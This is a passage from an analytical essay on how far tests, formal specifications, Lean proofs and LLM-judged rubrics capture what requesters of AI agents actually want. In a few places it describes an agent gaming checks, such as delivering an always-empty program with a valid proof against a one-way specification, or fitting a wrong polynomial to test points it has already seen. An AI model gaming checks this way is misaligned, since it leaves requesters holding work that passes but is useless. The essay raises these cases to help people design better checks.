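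Meyer's remedy is to write a formal specification and have a machine prove that the program meets it, with AI helping to draft both. He calls this "vibe-contracting", after vibe coding, the practice of accepting AI-written code with little or no review. He writes that tests give only "partial hints" compared with a proof. He doesn't recommend the effort for everything, such as a demo where the presenter can avoid the inputs that crash it.

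Lahiri sorts the possible statements into four ordered levels. The table shows each level for the task of finding the elements two lists share.

| Level | What the requester writes | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|
| Test | For [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the result is [2,3] | The inputs listed |
| Code contract | A condition that the program evaluates as it runs | Every run that takes place |
| Logical contract | A condition on all inputs, in a language with a program verifier | Every possible input |
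| Domain-specific language | A complete description from which a tool generates the program | Every possible input, if the tool is correct |

A code contract can be as simple as an assertion that every element of the result occurs in both input lists. The contract keeps working after developers finish testing, but it reveals a mistake only when a real input triggers it. On Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs in Java projects, conditions written by language models caught only one bug in eight, though some of those were bugs that an established tool had missed.

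Domain-specific languages, specialised notations for one kind of problem, go furthest. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the prose standards for internet protocols into precise descriptions of data formats. Another tool then generates parsers in C or Rust from these descriptions and proves them correct. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard formats. At this level the specification is the program, as it was when the requester wrote a one-line solution to the duplicates task, but here the requester saves work because the tool writes the low-level code and ensures that it handles memory safely. The method works only if somebody has already designed a suitable language.

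### One property of sorting is too weak

*Property-based testing* falls between single examples and proofs. The programmer writes a property, which is a condition that must hold for every input, and a tool generates hundreds of inputs and checks the property on each result. The programmer doesn't have to work out any expected outputs. The fuzzer that Stenström used on JustHTML tested perhaps the simplest property, that the parser doesn't crash.

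Meyer recommended a similar combination in 2008, with contracts as the oracle and machine-generated inputs. He thought that manual test cases go deeper because they reflect an understanding of the problem, while automatic ones cover a wider range of inputs, including extreme values that people might overlook. Random inputs often reveal more faults than supposedly cleverer choices.

The difficulty is choosing the property. For a program that sorts a list of integers, the obvious one is that the output is in order. The table shows what some programs would return for [3,1,3,2], and whether each output has that property and two others.

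| Program | Result | In order | Same length as the input | Same elements, each as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the list | [1,2,3,3] | yes | yes | yes |
| Return an empty list | [] | yes | no | no |
| Sort and drop repeats | [1,2,3] | yes | no | no |
| Count up from 0 | [0,1,2,3] | yes | yes | no |
| Return the input unchanged | [3,1,3,2] | no | yes | yes |

A correct sorting program returns a list that is in order and contains the same elements as the input, each as often as before. For every list of integers, exactly one output meets both conditions, so together they fix the answer without prescribing how to sort. A check that the output is in order would, by itself, accept a program that always returns an empty list. Adding a check that the length stays the same would still accept a program that ignores the input numbers and counts up from 0.

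The two conditions no longer determine a single output if the list contains more than integers. When a program sorts employees by age, two people aged 40 can come out in either order, and the requester may care which. The conditions also don't cover speed. A program that tried every ordering until it found a sorted one would meet both conditions on every list, but with 30 elements it could run for longer than the age of the universe.

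The property covers all inputs, but the tool still checks it on only a sample of them. If the program fails only on lists with more than a million elements, a few hundred short lists won't reveal the failure. Showing that the property holds for every input requires a proof.

### A proof that accepts the empty list

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every input. Lahiri discusses a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for the task of finding the shared elements of two lists, a and b. Its main line is:

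`ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))`

In words, if x is in the result, then x is in both a and b. A second line rules out repeated elements. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but the arrow points only one way, so the line forbids elements that don't belong in the result without requiring the ones that do. Replacing `==>` with `<==>`, which means "if and only if", fixes this. For the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the two versions, both with the line about repeats, treat possible results as follows.

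| Result | Accepted with `==>` | Accepted with `<==>` |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3] | yes | yes |
| [3,2] | yes | yes |
| [2] | yes | no |
| [] | yes | no |
| [2,5] | no | no |
| [2,2,3] | no | no |

The empty list passes the one-way version because it contains no element that could break the rule. An agent could therefore deliver a program that always returns an empty list, with a valid proof that it meets the specification for every pair of lists. A single test that expects [2,3] would reject that program.

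An automatic method found the fault using such examples. It takes a test case, replaces the correct answer with a wrong one, and checks whether the specification rejects it. In the same evaluation, the method found three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two that contradicted themselves because of copying mistakes. So even people who write general statements need examples to check them. Lahiri treats the levels as complementary for this reason. He has also built TiCoder, a tool that asks users to approve or reject examples where the request is ambiguous.

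Even a correct specification leaves out whatever its author treated as given. According to Meyer, a proof about a program doesn't cover the compiler and machine it depends on, unless someone has proved those correct too. It usually doesn't cover speed or ease of use either. The session bug in vinext suggests that a specification could also state the right response to every possible request without covering what happens when two requests arrive at the same moment. Lahiri lists this as an unsolved problem, asking what a postcondition would mean for code that responds to events as they occur.

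### The Riemann hypothesis as a task

Mathematics avoids most of these complications, because a theorem doesn't have to run on a machine or respond to users. It is the best case for the view that a check can specify the whole task.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and its checker accepts them only if every step follows. Writing formal proofs used to be extremely slow. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI generated 13 million lines in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

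*Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents open problems in a form that an AI system can work on directly. Each problem is a statement in Lean with a marked gap where the proof should go. The statement is the task, and Lean's proof checker verifies whether a submission solves it.

The largest example came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, but its Lean statement can be written in words as one sentence: for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½.

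Nobody has to judge those 17 million lines. A requester who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true will accept any valid proof, however strange, so the check produces no false acceptances. It would falsely reject a correct proof on paper until someone translated it into Lean, but this doesn't harm a requester who already has a proof that passes.

Someone who wants to understand why the Riemann Hypothesis is true needs more than the Lean checks. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks don't explain the proof and that Alpöge released no paper that people could read.

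The day after the release, the maintainers and users of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several independent programs had checked the proof. Using several programs mattered because a checker can have bugs, and Lean had already had a bug that affected whether it could be trusted to reject false proofs. Two of the programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

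Machines did all of this work, but no machine could confirm that Mathlib's statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. The communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory, who had examined the statement carefully, to confirm this.

### Whether the statement is the right one

A valid proof covers every case of its statement, so it doesn't depend on a sample. But the statement may still differ from what people meant by it, and even the Riemann hypothesis needed some attention to make sure the two matched.

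The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives it an arbitrary one. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the mathematician David Loeffler announced a Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis whose first version didn't exclude s = 1, and two colleagues pointed out the danger. If the arbitrary value had been 0, s = 1 would have been a zero with real part 1, which contradicts the hypothesis. Loeffler and Michael Stoll acknowledge in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that the statement would then have been "trivially false". The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the first version was equivalent to one that excludes s = 1, but its author had not made sure of that.

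Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, gives a simpler example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A careless translation into Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The translated statement is false, because a, b and c can all be 0, but Lean still accepts it as well formed.

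This kind of mistake is relatively safe, because nobody can prove a false statement. The agent wastes time, but the requester doesn't receive a worthless result. A mistake is more dangerous when it makes the statement easier than the problem it stands for.

That happened with mathematician Paul Erdős's problem 124. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of the problem. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Buzzard asked for someone who knew Erdős's problems to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes mathematician Terence Tao's later explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem followed from a known result. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle solved this easier version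 within hours.

Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle, believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the text of the problem. The proof was valid and, if he was right, the translation was accurate, but the written problem didn't match what Erdős had meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), which classifies errors in collections of Lean problems, has a category for cases like this, where the original wording is ambiguous, incomplete or false.

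When a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, a useless answer can also pass the test. Suppose the task is to determine which numbers have a certain property. "The set of numbers that have the property" is a correct answer with a trivial proof, but no mathematician would be satisfied with it. The requester wants a *useful* description, and usefulness is hard to state formally.

### How much there is to read

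The risk of a wrong statement depends heavily on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, describes the risk as relatively low for these conjectures because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. Other statements rest on long chains of definitions, and a reader has to trust every one.

Buzzard describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that AI wrote, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is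 correct is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but much weaker evidence against mistakes that would make it easier to prove.

People can also misjudge what a formal proof proves. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Buzzard, the code for about 38 of these doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that the paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

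Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, make a similar complaint about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They argue that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. That wouldn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, as long as the Lean statement is right, but it would matter to anyone relying on the written argument, because Lean would have checked a different one.

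Bastounis and his co-authors also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This result covers mathematical texts as a whole, so a number theorist can still read one sentence about the zeta function and agree that it is correct.

Benchmark designers therefore still rely on human reviewers. Epoch AI, a research group, built a benchmark from 68 of Erdős's conjectures. It took 50 of the statements from *Formal Conjectures* and used AI to translate the others. The mathematician Thomas Bloom reviewed each of those translations. Epoch AI accepts a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so a model can still succeed if the conjecture is false.

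An agent can miss errors in the statement it is trying to prove. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of review by the AI working on them. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposing bigger changes to the structure of the proof. A person found counterexamples and realised that the statements were false. The paper recommends that people review every statement before an agent tries to prove it, and reread it whenever the agent remains stuck.

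## The case that requirements are found by looking at results

A mathematician who finds a mistake in a Lean statement can correct it by going back to the theorem they meant. But someone who asks an agent for a report or an app often knows only roughly what they want, and works out the rest by looking at what the agent produces. In that case, a check written before the first attempt can't be a complete specification, however careful its author, because S itself is still unclear.

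### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this happening in tests of EvalGen, a tool that helps people write checks for a language model's output. GPT-4 suggests criteria, and the user edits them. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for another model that judges the output. Meanwhile, the user marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those marks.

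Nine people who build products on language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. They worked with 100 tweets and GPT-3.5 Turbo's list of up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each one. The model was instructed not to extract hashtags.

The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded. Shankar and her co-authors named this *criteria drift*. Some participants saw a new kind of bad output and wanted a new criterion for it. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two of them at first failed any output with an item that wasn't a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

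The rule about hashtags turned out to have two meanings. If a tweet contains "#Nike", the model could follow the rule by listing "Nike" without the symbol or by leaving the company out. One participant noticed both kinds of output and had to rethink the rule, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others wanted opposite outputs, but EvalGen gave them the same check, which only looked for the # character. That check matched the grades of the participant who wanted "Nike" in the list.

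Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs, but a study of nine people in short sessions can't establish that. The researchers also chose the task, and most participants, who kept it unchanged, were grading work they had never needed. Someone who had wanted those lists for months might have started with firmer criteria. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the matter, and compare graders to judges in court, who keep refining a standard as new cases arrive. The analogy is plausible, but their study didn't test it.

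It is also unclear how much of the drift was learning. The participant who noticed the two readings of the hashtag rule found a real gap in it. The two who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised it was too strict, or may have got used to what GPT-3.5 could do. One of these two also mentioned giving bad grades only to be consistent with earlier ones.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gives more reason for caution. Its evaluators judged chatbot answers over several rounds and reinterpreted the criteria as they went. They became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and they tended to trust answers with many sources without considering whether those sources were genuine or relevant. Domain experts can revise criteria more successfully. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study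 of a team building a chatbot, experts made their criteria more descriptive while reviewing them, then disagreed with some of the automated scores when they saw them beside the outputs.

### Reading outputs before writing evaluations

This view implies reading a system's outputs before writing evaluations for it. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, answer "Generally no", whereas Anthropic advises writing evaluations early. They argue that a language model, unlike ordinary software with its predictable failures, can fail in so many ways that a team can't guess which ones will matter, so the team would spend its effort on imagined errors and miss the real ones. They make an exception for a constraint that the team already knows exactly, such as never mentioning competitors.

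Their alternative is *error analysis*, which they set out in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (2025):

1. The team collects records of real conversations with its system, or generates some if it has no users yet.
2. Someone who knows the field reads at least 30 of them and writes free-form notes on what went wrong. Beginners should note only the first failure in each record, because an early mistake often causes the later ones.
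3. The team groups the notes into categories of failure and counts each category.
4. An AI agent searches the other records for more cases, and the reader accepts or rejects its suggestions. They stop when new records no longer reveal new kinds of failure or change the existing categories. A pool of about 100 varied records is usually enough to work with.

Suppose a letting agency has an assistant that books viewings. The team might plan an evaluation for rudeness, then find from the notes that the assistant is always polite but keeps offering flats that are already rented. The team would then write its first evaluation for the unavailable flats.

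A category that first appears in the fortieth record may also apply to the thirty-nine before it. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that checks the earlier records for each new pattern. This solves one problem caused by criteria drift, which is that the reader judged the early records by different criteria from the late ones.

Husain and Shankar teach a course on evaluations and write from experience. Neither article compares a team that read outputs first with one that wrote evaluations first, so their evidence is no better than Anthropic's on this point.

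tianpan.co's *Your Eval Suite Is the Product Spec You Refused to Write*, a post on a software blog, takes the opposite side: "The eval is the spec." Its complaint is about product documents that ask for a "concise" assistant. An answer of 200 words is too long for someone who wanted a number, and one of 12 words is too short for someone who wanted the reasoning. The post recommends that the team collect ten answers that are suitably short and ten that are too long, and agree on them before anyone builds the feature.

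The post also tries to reconcile the two positions. It accepts that a team has to discover its system's failures by reading outputs, but argues that the team can decide beforehand what the product should do, including what it should refuse to do. This division is sensible for refusals but works less well for "concise", because a team that sorts twenty answers into two groups is grading outputs, even if a person wrote them. The team may well change its mind about the cutoff partway through.

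Husain and Shankar don't deny that an evaluation can become a specification. The notes to their Lenny's Newsletter interview, *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, describe good evaluation prompts as living product requirements documents. The disagreement is about when people can write such prompts.

### Spec-driven development and the waterfall objection

Programmers are having the same argument about specifications in prose. In *spec-driven development*, a developer, usually with an agent's help, writes a structured description of what the software should do before the agent writes the code. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) distinguishes three levels of commitment to that document. Some developers use it for only one task. Others keep it and update it whenever they change the feature. At the most ambitious level, people edit only the specification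 and leave the code entirely to the agent.

Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, often writes some form of specification for an agent first and finds it valuable, but had mixed results with the dedicated tools. When asked to fix a small bug, Amazon's Kiro produced four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria. GitHub's spec-kit researched the existing code and described its classes, but the agent treated those descriptions as instructions and built the classes again. A third tool, Tessl, generated different code on repeated runs of the same specification, so Böckeler kept making it more specific. Böckeler worries more generally that a long document written in advance gets in the way of working in small steps, which has been the best way for developers to stay in control of software.

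Critics say spec-driven development revives the *waterfall* method, in which a team finishes the requirements, then the design, and only then starts programming. Zaninotto (2025), in *Spec-Driven Development*, describes a developer who wanted a time-tracking app to show the current date, for which Spec-kit generated eight files with 1,300 lines of text. Zaninotto prefers to pick the riskiest assumption, build the simplest experiment to test it, and continue from there. He made a 3D sculpting tool this way with Claude Code in about ten hours, without a specification. He corrected the program when the agent had misunderstood him, and also when it had understood him but his idea didn't work well. A better specification could have prevented the misunderstandings, but he had to see his idea implemented before he could reject it.

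Kent Beck, who devised the Extreme Programming method, finds it "bizarre" to assume that nobody will learn anything during implementation that would change the specification (quoted in Fowler, 2026, *Fragments*).

Brooker (2026), in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, replies that nobody has to make that assumption. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who has written for Kiro's blog, says that developers shouldn't write the whole specification in advance. They should iterate as usual, but revise the specification and let the agent update the code. GitHub's *What is Spec-Driven Development?* likewise lists "multi-step refinement" among the method's principles.

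This answers the charge of waterfall by agreeing with the critics about requirements. Brooker writes that the requirements of a project are very rarely all known at the start, and that discovering them is often one of the goals of development. Brooker and Zaninotto still disagree about where to record a discovery. Brooker would put it in the specification, whereas Zaninotto would just tell the agent.

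Practice seems to match this. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners, including eight who make tools for spec-driven development. Some said that drafting a specification with an agent had made their own aims clearer. One reads the agent's draft while asking, "is that what I want?" The draft is therefore a result to react to before any code exists. Participants still kept refining their specifications as they learned from the software what was needed, and some who had only a vague idea built a prototype first.

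The researchers also examined 266 active projects and found that 81.5% of the specification files had only one recorded version. This figure can't show how often developers changed their minds, because the count loses a file's history when the file is moved. The most common tool starts a new file for every change and moves it when the change is finished.

Projects with better specifications tend to have a smaller share of bug fixes among their code changes. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) scored the specifications of 114 open-source projects. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of recorded code changes in the top third and 20.4% in the bottom third. The top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, against 3 in the bottom third, and larger teams may both write better specifications and make fewer mistakes. The result doesn't favour writing the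 whole specification first, because a high-scoring specification could have been revised many times.

### How a model scores a memo

Developers can at least run an app and see whether it works. For a report or a design, many different results would be acceptable and no program can recognise them all. The usual check is a *rubric*, a list of criteria in plain language, which a language model applies as follows:

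1. A person or a model writes the criteria and gives each one a number of points.
2. A program sends the judging model the task, the result and one criterion, and asks whether the result meets it. Many systems also ask for the evidence.
3. The program repeats this for every criterion and adds up the points.
4. If the requester needs a test and not just a score, they set a pass mark.

Suppose a manager wants a memo of at most 150 words on whether to renew the office lease. Renewing would cost £240,000 a year for five years, a smaller office on the same street would cost £150,000 a year, and half the desks in the current office are empty. The agent has these facts and writes:

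> I recommend renewing the lease on our current office because everyone already knows where it is. Renewing costs £240,000 a year, and the smaller office costs £150,000. The main risk is that the lift may break down.

| Criterion | Points | What the memo offers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends one option in the first sentence | 3 | Renew |
| Gives the correct yearly cost of both options | 3 | £240,000 and £150,000 |
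| Names a risk of the recommended option | 2 | The lift |
| Gives a reason for the recommendation | 1 | Everyone knows the address |
| Has at most 150 words | 1 | Fewer than 50 |

The memo scores ten out of ten, but the manager would reject it because it recommends spending an extra £450,000 over five years on desks that nobody uses, without discussing those desks. The judging model scored the memo correctly, since it meets every criterion as written.

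The manager could have seen this gap in advance with a little more thought. To fix it, the manager adds a criterion that the memo must weigh the difference in rent against the empty desks. The next memo does that, recommends the smaller office, and again gets full marks. The manager realizes only after reading this memo that the board will ask how long the move would interrupt work. The question hadn't come up before because the first memo recommended staying.

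### How well model judges agree with people

A judging model can also misapply the rubric. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured this on 2,458 pairs of a result and a criterion. The results included research reports and long records of coding agents at work, and human annotators had decided whether each result met its criterion. In one simplified example, an assistant's hidden instructions told it not to reveal a secret key or mention that rule. The assistant refused to reveal the key but cited the rule as its reason. This failed the criterion that it not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions, but the judge passed the response because it had refused to reveal the key.

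The scores average a judge's accuracy on criteria that the result met and on criteria that it didn't, so guessing gets 50.

| | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 94.5 |
| Coding records | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) | 90.5 |

The best models were thus about as accurate as people, and newer ones have since appeared. But Peng and colleagues had first removed criteria that called for a subjective preference or that annotators couldn't decide from the evidence. They would have kept "has at most 150 words" and dropped "is persuasive". Their result shows that a good model can apply a clear criterion, which is the easier part of the job.

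*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It took 1,000 medical conversations and reversed the criterion for each while leaving the answer unchanged. A judge that follows the rubric should then reverse its verdict, but the judge did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty even though the researchers checked by hand. Still, the shortfall is so large that the judge was probably often relying on its general impression of the answer.

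Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clarifying a rubric reduces disagreement among judges, using five models as the judges. They identified the criteria on which the models disagreed most and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them, without consulting any human ratings. For summaries of news articles, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to about 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. For medical conversations and general chat, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

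The clearer rubric made the judges more consistent about which summaries belonged in T, but it brought T no closer to S. The models that rewrote and applied the criteria had no new information about what the experts valued. Someone would have had to get that from the experts, most likely by showing them summaries.

### Adding the criterion to the next test

Someone who holds that the test is the specification can reply that the test can develop along with the manager's intent. Once the manager has thought of the interruption to work, the manager can add it to the rubric, and every later memo has to address it.

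*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) automates this step for spreadsheet tasks. In its example, a user asks for a column of totals. One attempt fills the column with formulas, and another pastes in the sums as fixed numbers. Both meet the criterion that each total must be correct, but only the formulas will update when someone changes a sales figure. The rubric's missing criterion is easy to overlook until someone compares the two attempts. RubricCraft looks for such differences, adds criteria for them and grades the attempts again.

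On 259 tasks, RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that a model wrote from only the task and the original spreadsheet. The attempts probably explain little of this improvement. RubricCraft also had more detailed instructions and was given the differences between the reference solution and the original spreadsheet. It kept most of its first rubrics unchanged, and repairs based on a single attempt did not change the grading.

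Better evidence comes from rubric repairs based on attempts by three different models. On 27 tasks, these repairs raised the share of required corrections that the rubric covered from 38.5% to 48.6%. AI agents reviewed 19 of the repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric and four made it worse. In one kind of bad repair, the new rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made, much as participants in the EvalGen study may have lowered their standard for proper nouns to suit GPT-3.5. So a criterion drawn from results can bring the test closer to what the models do instead of what the requester wants.

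A list of criteria found this way also has to be turned into a test. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool based on criteria drift, argues that the criteria must combine into rules that cover every input, including edge cases. The manager still has to decide whether to pass a memo that ignores the interruption but is otherwise excellent.

The larger concession is that in the first round, reading the result is part of specifying the task. The first agent works from a test that lacks whatever the requester will learn from that result. The agent may still deliver something acceptable, because a capable agent can fill gaps sensibly and might have discussed the interruption unprompted. But the manager can't tell this from a passing result on the test, and so has to read the memo.

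How much this matters depends on how often the task recurs. A company whose assistant will hold a million conversations can have someone read a hundred of them, improve the test, and then use it to check most of the rest. The manager, however, needs only one memo about the lease. By the time the rubric is complete, the manager has read several drafts and could have added the missing sentence by hand. The rubric will also be of little use for the next memo, which is about hiring.

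Even for a recurring task, the review of results may never be finished. Husain and Shankar stop reading when they learn nothing new from further records, but they recommend repeating the analysis frequently. Shankar and colleagues point out that switching to a new model changes the outputs, which can change the criteria.

The reply also works only if someone adds the criterion discovered late to the test. The Next.js developers never did this with their rule about stored responses.

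## When a finite set of tests determines the answer

Suppose a requester knows exactly what they want and can supply the right output for any input. S is then settled, but they can write only a finite number of tests, and most programs accept an unlimited number of inputs.

In Meyer's quiz, a second formula matched squaring on all six values. It is easy to construct such a formula for any list of tests. With tests at 0, 1 and 2, x² + x(x−1)(x−2) passes because the extra term is 0 at all three inputs, but at 3 it gives 15 instead of 9. Adding a test at 3 rules out this formula, but x² + x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) still passes because its extra term has one factor for each tested input. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) states the general result that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs that give different outputs on other inputs.

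So if the requester cares about the output for every number, T is always larger than S. Tests can make the two equal only if something else has already ruled out most programs.

### Polynomials of limited degree

Suppose the requester knows that the program computes a polynomial of degree at most 2, which has the form ax² + bx + c. Three tests then determine it. If two such polynomials agree at 0, 1 and 2, their difference is zero at three points. The difference also has degree at most 2, and a polynomial of that degree has at most two zeros unless it is zero everywhere. So the two polynomials are identical. In the same way, d + 1 tests determine any polynomial of degree at most d. The first rival to x² has degree 3, so the requester can exclude it before running any tests.

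Two tests are enough for a polynomial of any degree if we instead assume that its coefficients are non-negative whole numbers. Suppose the output for 1 is 6. That is the sum of the coefficients, so none of them is larger than 6 and each is a single digit. If the output for 10 is 321, its digits are the coefficients, and the polynomial is 3x² + 2x + 1. The second input only has to be larger than the first output.

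A polynomial of degree 10 in 20 variables can have 30,045,015 coefficients, and it takes that many tests to determine them all. But by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a few random tests are almost certain to expose a wrong polynomial. If a program computes the wrong polynomial, of degree at most d, and the tester picks the value of each variable at random from N numbers, the output will be right with probability at most d/N. With d = 10 and N = 1,000, a wrong program passes one test at most 1% of the time, and three independent tests at most once in a million.

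The lemma applies only if the program already exists when the tester picks the points. An agent that saw the three points first could easily find a wrong polynomial that gives the right output at all of them.

### Programs with a limited number of states

In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow (1978) proved a similar result for programs that react to a series of inputs. A *finite-state machine* has a fixed number of states, and its response to an input depends only on its current state. Chow's example reads characters one at a time and prints only the comments, which start with /* and end with */. It needs four states: outside a comment, just after a slash, inside a comment, and just after a star inside a comment.

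The method works as follows:

1. The tester estimates the largest number of states that the correct machine could have.
2. The tester writes input sequences that reach every state of the known machine and try every input there.
3. After each sequence, the tester adds further inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine has moved to.
4. If there could be extra states, the tester also inserts every possible string of inputs up to that number in length before the inputs from step 3.

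If the outputs are all correct, the machine responds correctly to every sequence of inputs, however long. Chow used the method to check a design against a prose specification, and people judged the outputs. But the theorem applies to any two machines, so it also covers testing an agent's program against a correct diagram.

Trying every input in every state would not be enough without step 3, because a machine can give the right output and still move to the wrong state, and the mistake then shows up only later. In a process-control system, Chow found a subtle error of this kind that a test of every branch could have missed.

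The amount of testing depends mainly on the estimate in step 1. A graphics system with 7 states and 18 inputs needed about 400 test sequences when Chow assumed there were no extra states. Each extra state multiplies that number by roughly 18, so allowing for two would require about 130,000. Somebody also has to know the right output for every sequence. Part of a telephone system needed only 135 sequences, but people had carefully checked just a few of them when Chow published the method.

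The estimate is a guess, as Chow acknowledges, and ordinary programs can easily exceed it. A program that first fails on its 1,001st request needs enough states to count the requests before it. Every real computer has finite memory and is therefore a finite-state machine, but Peleska (2008) notes that the number of possible states is far too large for complete testing to be practical. A single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

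*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) limits how many inputs it takes to reach the extra states from states the tester already knows how to reach, rather than how many extra states there are. For a model with 55 states and 13 inputs, allowing two further inputs covers faulty machines with up to 9,309 states. A suite complete in this sense also catches every fault covered by Chow's assumption of two extra states, but it can still miss a fault that appears only after a thousand requests.

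### Tests from which someone could infer the program

In these examples the tester knows the form of the program. In 1983, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker proposed a criterion that applies more widely. As Fraser and Walkinshaw explain it in *Assessing and generating test sets in terms of behavioural adequacy* (2015), a set of tests is adequate if someone could infer an accurate model of the program from the inputs and outputs alone.

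One example is a program that takes a person's height and weight and returns a category such as "normal" or "overweight". Five tests run every branch and path of the code, so by the usual measures they are thorough. But the program wrongly returns "overweight" for a body mass index between 21 and 25, and none of the five people tested is in that range. Someone who saw only the five results could not work out how height and weight determine the category, so the tests fail Weyuker's criterion.

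Bergadano and Gunetti, in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, point out that the definition assumes a particular procedure for inferring the program, and that almost every such procedure starts from a fixed class of possible programs. They use such a class to generate tests. Their method takes a program and a finite list of alternatives, finds an alternative that agrees with the program on all the tests so far, and looks for an input on which the two differ. That input becomes a new test. If there is no such input, the two programs are equivalent and the alternative is removed from the list. The process ends when no alternatives are left.

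For the seven programs in the table on removing duplicates, three tests are enough:

- [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,3,4].
- [4,3,2,3,1] gives [4,2,1].
- An empty list gives an empty list.

Of the seven candidates, only the program that drops repeated numbers and keeps the order passes all three tests, so the tests are a complete specification for choosing among those seven. But an agent can write many other programs, and some of them would also pass.

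The method also has to determine whether two programs ever differ. Budd and Angluin showed in 1982 that any algorithm that always finds adequate tests would have to solve this problem. If a computer could always produce tests that separate a program from every alternative that behaves differently, it could determine whether any two programs are equivalent by treating one as an alternative to the other and running both on the tests. No algorithm can determine equivalence for all programs, so none can always produce adequate tests.

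Such tests may exist even when nobody can find them. For any single program, one test is enough to establish whether it is correct. If the program is wrong, any input on which it fails will do, and if it is right, no test is needed. But only someone who already knew whether the program was correct could choose the test this way.

### How many random tests are enough

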